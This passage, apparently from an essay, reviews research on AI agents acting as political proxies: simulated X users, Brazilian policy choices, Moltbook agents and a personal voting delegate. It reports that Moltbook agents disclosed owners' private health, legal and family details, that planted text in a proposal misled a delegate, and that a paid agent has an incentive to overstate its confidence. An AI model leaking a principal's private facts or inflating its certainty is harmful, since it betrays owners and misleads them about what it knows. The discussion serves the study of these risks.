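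To test whether private records are worth handing over, researchers could interview people who also agree to share their emails, then compare simulations built from the interview, the emails and both. On the General Social Survey, the simulation built from emails would have to score above the 67.1% that Park and colleagues obtained from a fifth of an interview. If it didn't, an owner would do better to give her proxy a half-hour interview than years of emails.

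## Trials of agents that post, choose or vote for real people

Besides answering surveys, a proxy would have to argue, choose between policies and vote. Researchers have tried out agents that do each of these things for real people.

### Agents built from posting histories

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had language models stand in for 1,186 users of X and reply to political posts from the 2024 American presidential campaign that those users had replied to themselves. They tested six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek in two ways. In one, the model received only a score for the user's political leaning. In the other, it received the user's name, bio and 30 of their tweets instead.

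A program classified every reply, human or artificial, as pro-Republican (+1), neutral (0) or pro-Democratic (−1). It classified 50 of each user's own messages in the same way, and the researchers rounded the average to +1, 0 or −1 to get the user's leaning. They then calculated

consistency = 1 − average of |leaning − reply| / 2.

Suppose a Republican-leaning woman writes ten replies, of which six are pro-Republican, three neutral and one pro-Democratic. Her consistency is 1 − (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 0.75. A faithful agent would also score 0.75. An agent that backs the Republicans in all ten replies scores a perfect 1, even though it is more partisan than she is.

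More information about a user made the agents more consistent, often too consistent. When DeepSeek's agents knew only that a user leaned Republican, about 45% of their replies took the Republican side. With the user's tweets, 95% did. For neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The larger Mistral and DeepSeek models exaggerated partisan users' politics, while the larger Gemini model came closest to the users' real politics.

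The agents also exaggerated people's style. About 13% of the human tweets contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, but Mistral's agents used them in more than 49% of replies. In DeepSeek's pro-Democratic replies, the rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common as in real ones. Nudo and colleagues found that the models caricatured users on both sides, but right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. If voting proxies had the same fault, the errors on the two sides would not fully cancel out.

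In Park and colleagues' survey simulations, by contrast, richer personal information reduced exaggeration. This may be because a two-hour interview covers someone's whole life, whereas these tweets came from an election debate and showed people at their most political. The instructions also limited replies to 100 characters, leaving little room for doubts. A proxy that learned mainly from its owner's political posts would exaggerate in the same way. People with firm opinions on policy but no party might be the worst affected, because the program labelled messages neutral unless they explicitly supported one side.

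### Choosing between policies in Brazil

To explore augmented democracy, Hidalgo and his colleagues ran an experiment in Brazil that studied choices instead of posts. On a website called Brazucracia, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, or about 33 each. Seven of the 67 proposals came from a third candidate, Ciro Gomes. Gudiño-Rosero explains that the researchers trained models on the choices of half the volunteers and tested them on the other half. The models were given the test volunteers' age group, sex, education, location and political leaning, but none of their choices.

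Llama 2 was right about 77% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon were right 69% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers also tested six models against the rule that people follow their own side's programme. They compared results separately for left-wing and right-wing volunteers and for Lula's and Bolsonaro's proposals, and the models did better than the rule in 21 of the 24 comparisons. All three exceptions involved left-wing volunteers choosing one of Bolsonaro's proposals, which is the kind of choice that a proxy for people with mixed views most needs to predict.

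When both proposals came from the same candidate, the models could not rely on party loyalty, but they were still right 65% to 77% of the time. Some of this success may come from knowing which proposals are popular. If 75% of Brazilians would rather curb tax evasion than privatise state companies, a model that learns this from half the volunteers can predict correctly for 75% of the others without any information about them. A fairer baseline would always predict the proposal that won more often in the training data.

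The models received identical descriptions of any two people with the same demographic details and political leaning, so they could not distinguish between them. They were also more accurate for left-wing and college-educated volunteers. All the models date from before 2025 and none saw personal records, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a current model with access to someone's emails would perform.

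The same predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in how often the full group chose each proposal. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised the share to about 75%.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026) argues that such systems should support political decisions rather than make them, and that designers should ask which people a digital twin is accurate for. Gudiño-Rosero warns that people who trust their twins may stop learning about what they are voting on. Detailed personal profiles could also help a government monitor or manipulate its citizens. Since a few demographic facts were enough to improve the group estimates, Gudiño-Rosero suggests collecting as little personal data as possible, which is sensible for estimating public opinion but not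 for representing individuals.

### What agents revealed about their owners

The agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, could access much more personal data. Their owners run them with OpenClaw, an open-source program, and may use the same agents for everyday work. An agent can use its past chats with its owner and private files where the owner describes how it should behave. With the owner's permission, it can also use a browser and read documents, notes and spreadsheets on the owner's computer.

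*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts of 10,659 agents during the network's first week with up to ten recent tweets by each owner. It measured 43 features, such as subject, moral language, mood and punctuation. Agents resembled their owners on 37 of them, but only slightly. The median correlation was 0.067, and the highest was 0.174, for the use of capital letters.

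A language model scored the texts for political leaning, and the correlation was 0.061, which accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation between people. Ten tweets give only a rough picture of a person, so the true resemblance may be stronger. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same person's writing style on two platforms correlated at only about 0.10 to 0.15.

Moltbook was also a poor place to test how faithfully agents represent their owners' politics, because nobody had asked them to do so and they rarely discussed politics. In the 29 pairs where both the owner and the agent took a clear political position, the correlation between their positions was 0.676. This suggests that agents may follow their owners when they do discuss politics, but 29 pairs are too few to rely on and are not typical of the rest.

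Some of the resemblance may have come from owners telling their agents what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that people were behind most of the network's viral posts. Li classified only 15.3% of active agents as autonomous, based on how regularly they posted. Luo and colleagues removed up to 20% of their agents as possibly human-controlled, and most of the correlations remained. But if Li is right, people may have been prompting many of the remaining agents too.

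Luo and colleagues also found that 34.6% of the agents had posted at least one personal detail about their owner that was not in the agent's public bio. A language model identified these posts, and the researchers found that 12% of a sample they checked were false alarms. Three-quarters of the posts mentioned the owner's work, and 2.4% mentioned health.

In three cases, Luo and colleagues found that an agent had disclosed serious matters that appeared in none of its owner's tweets. One agent described its owner's court cases, a dispute over an inheritance and a child's medical condition. Another wrote that its owner, who appeared on Twitter as a professional developer, was unemployed and had chronic pain. These owners had written only two to nine tweets each, so their tweets probably covered little of their lives. The researchers caution that the details may have appeared on other sites,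 come from the owner's instructions or been invented by the model.

If the details were true, the agents probably found them in a chat or a file rather than inferring them. Chats with an assistant may therefore contain private facts that emails and purchase records don't. One agent in the study mentioned its owner's complaints about a partner, including fantasies of living alone, which few people would put in an email. A proxy could learn a good deal about its owner's view of marriage from such remarks.

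However, owners will stop confiding in a proxy that repeats what they say. Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to disclose something about them. *Does Safety Molt?* describes a simulated network like Moltbook in which privacy violations nearly doubled when agents took part in longer social exchanges instead of answering in isolation. A proxy that deliberates with other people's proxies would take part in similar exchanges.

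### A personal voting delegate

Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford University (not the Hall of the Swedish survey experiment), tried delegating his own vote. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, he describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 to write a summary of his views on how companies should be run, including his preference for transparency and his distrust of concentrated power. He then gave the delegate a shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems.

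Hall chose a politically charged proposal to make the test hard. The delegate recommended voting no, although his preference for transparency might have suggested a yes. It reasoned that the proposal raised a contested ideological issue outside the company's business, and Hall recognised this reasoning as his own.

A coin toss would match Hall's vote half the time, so one match is weak evidence. Hall had also just set out the relevant principles, so the delegate had no hidden facts to infer. He doesn't say whether he wrote down his own vote before reading the recommendation. If he didn't, the recommendation may have influenced his vote, given that the Swedish voters readily defended answers they had never given.

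Hall also found that text planted in a proposal could mislead the delegate. He decided not to let it vote unsupervised.

Hall had more data when he built a second system to imitate ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. With the right instructions, the system agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals. Small changes to the instructions noticeably altered the result, and Hall seems to have refined the instructions on the same 35 proposals, so agreement on new ones might be lower. An advisory firm that applies set principles to thousands of proposals is probably also easier to imitate than a person.

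A proxy may also become less faithful while its owner's views stay the same. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and his co-workers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarise a technical document in 3,680 sessions. A manager quickly accepted the work in half the sessions, and in the rest rejected adequate work five or six times without saying what was wrong. The agents then answered political questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

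Agents that did the repetitive work expressed less faith in the social system, by about 2% to 5% of the scale. Pay and the manager's politeness had little effect. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for later copies of themselves. Copies that read notes from repetitive sessions showed a similar shift, even though their own work was easy. The notes rarely mentioned politics.

On the fuel-tax scale from 0 to 10, a shift of this size would be 0.2 to 0.5 points, enough to change the votes only of owners close to the cutoff. The agents in the experiment also had no owner to represent, and an owner's views might keep a proxy's answers consistent. The risk is worth checking because a proxy may also do its owner's chores, and its notes from a morning spent resubmitting a rejected insurance claim could affect how it votes that afternoon. A designer could keep the voting system's memory separate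 and regularly test the system on questions the owner has already answered.

### Asking the owner

Schneier and Sanders's rule, that a proxy should consult its owner when its information doesn't settle a question, could prevent many errors. To follow it, the proxy would have to detect when its answer is uncertain. Two signs are an estimated probability near 50% and an answer that changes for no good reason. In the Brazilian experiment, a model's choice sometimes depended on which proposal came first. A proxy could test each vote with the options in both orders and the proposal in several wordings, and consult its owner whenever the answers differed. Hall likewise recommends warning users when small changes in wording reverse a recommendation.

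A stable answer can still be wrong. Falcon gave the same answer in both orders more than 70% of the time and Mistral did so less often, yet their accuracy was almost identical. If a model wrongly infers partisanship from a neutral user's tweets, as DeepSeek did, rewording the question may produce the same mistake.

Even a proxy with perfectly calibrated probabilities will miss some errors. Suppose owners dislike one wrong vote as much as answering five questions. The proxy should then ask whenever its chance of error is above 20%, assuming the owner's answer reveals the correct vote. In the first version of the banker example, the proxy estimates a 46% chance that the owner supports regulation. Voting against it would therefore carry a 46% chance of error, so the proxy asks. Questioning 100 such people would correct about 46 votes.

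In the version where moral objectors are rare, the proxy estimates support at 14% and votes against without asking. Asking 100 people would correct only 14 votes, or about one for every seven questions, so by the owners' standard the proxy is right not to ask. But it still misrepresents nearly all of the moral objectors, because their records contain no sign that its prediction is wrong.

A proxy could find some of these errors by also asking about a few randomly chosen votes on which it is confident. Suppose it is wrong about an objector on 20 banking measures in a row. If it checks 5% of its confident votes, the chance that it asks her about at least one of the 20 is

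1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If it checks 10%, the chance is 88%. One unexpected answer would then be a good reason to ask her more about banking. Errors that share a cause are easier to find this way than random ones.

The best follow-up question is often about the owner's reasons. Asking the former banker about capital requirements settles one vote, but asking why she left banking could also help with votes on bonuses and payday loans. Her records can't supply the reason if she never wrote it down. Broad questions like this also save time. The 114th Congress considered more than 9,000 bills in two years, so a proxy that was unsure about 30% of them and asked about each one separately would ask its owner about 26 questions a week.

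People may misjudge how best to convey their preferences, though. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent that learned from people's choices with one that learned from what they said they wanted. For about three-quarters of participants, choices conveyed their preferences at least as well as statements did. Many still delegated to the agent that served them worse, and those who picked the statement-based agent mistakenly believed, on average, that it was the better one. A proxy should therefore also ask its owner to choose between concrete proposals, as the Brazilian volunteers did, and use the owner's explanations to work out what the choices have in common.

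A proxy might also have an incentive not to ask the person it represents. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studied an AI agent that reported its confidence to a user and earned a fee when the user delegated to it. A company that was paid for each vote its proxies cast would likewise profit from making them sound sure. The agent's predictions of how the user would respond were close in 66.7% of cases, compared with 73.0% for giving the same best answer every time, though this difference could be due to chance.

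The owner can also answer wrongly. If Ruth misstates her settled opinion at random 11% of the time, asking her once is pointless when the proxy is already 90% sure of it. Asking her three times, far enough apart for the errors to be independent, and taking the majority answer would give the right result about 97% of the time. Repetition would help less on a subject she has never thought about.

An owner also has to decide how her proxy should respond to new arguments. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), in which AI agents represented people in policy discussions, asked participants whether they wanted their agent to defend their opinions or adapt them as new information came up. A proxy should ask its owner this at the start, because the answer helps determine whether it should model her current opinions or her considered ones.

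If a person wants the proxy to represent her considered opinions, asking her a quick question before a vote is not enough, because she would only give the answer she holds today. The proxy could first show her a short, balanced briefing and hide its prediction until she has answered. But its choice of arguments could sway her, and she would have done much of the work of voting herself. She would probably accept this only for the few votes she cares about most.
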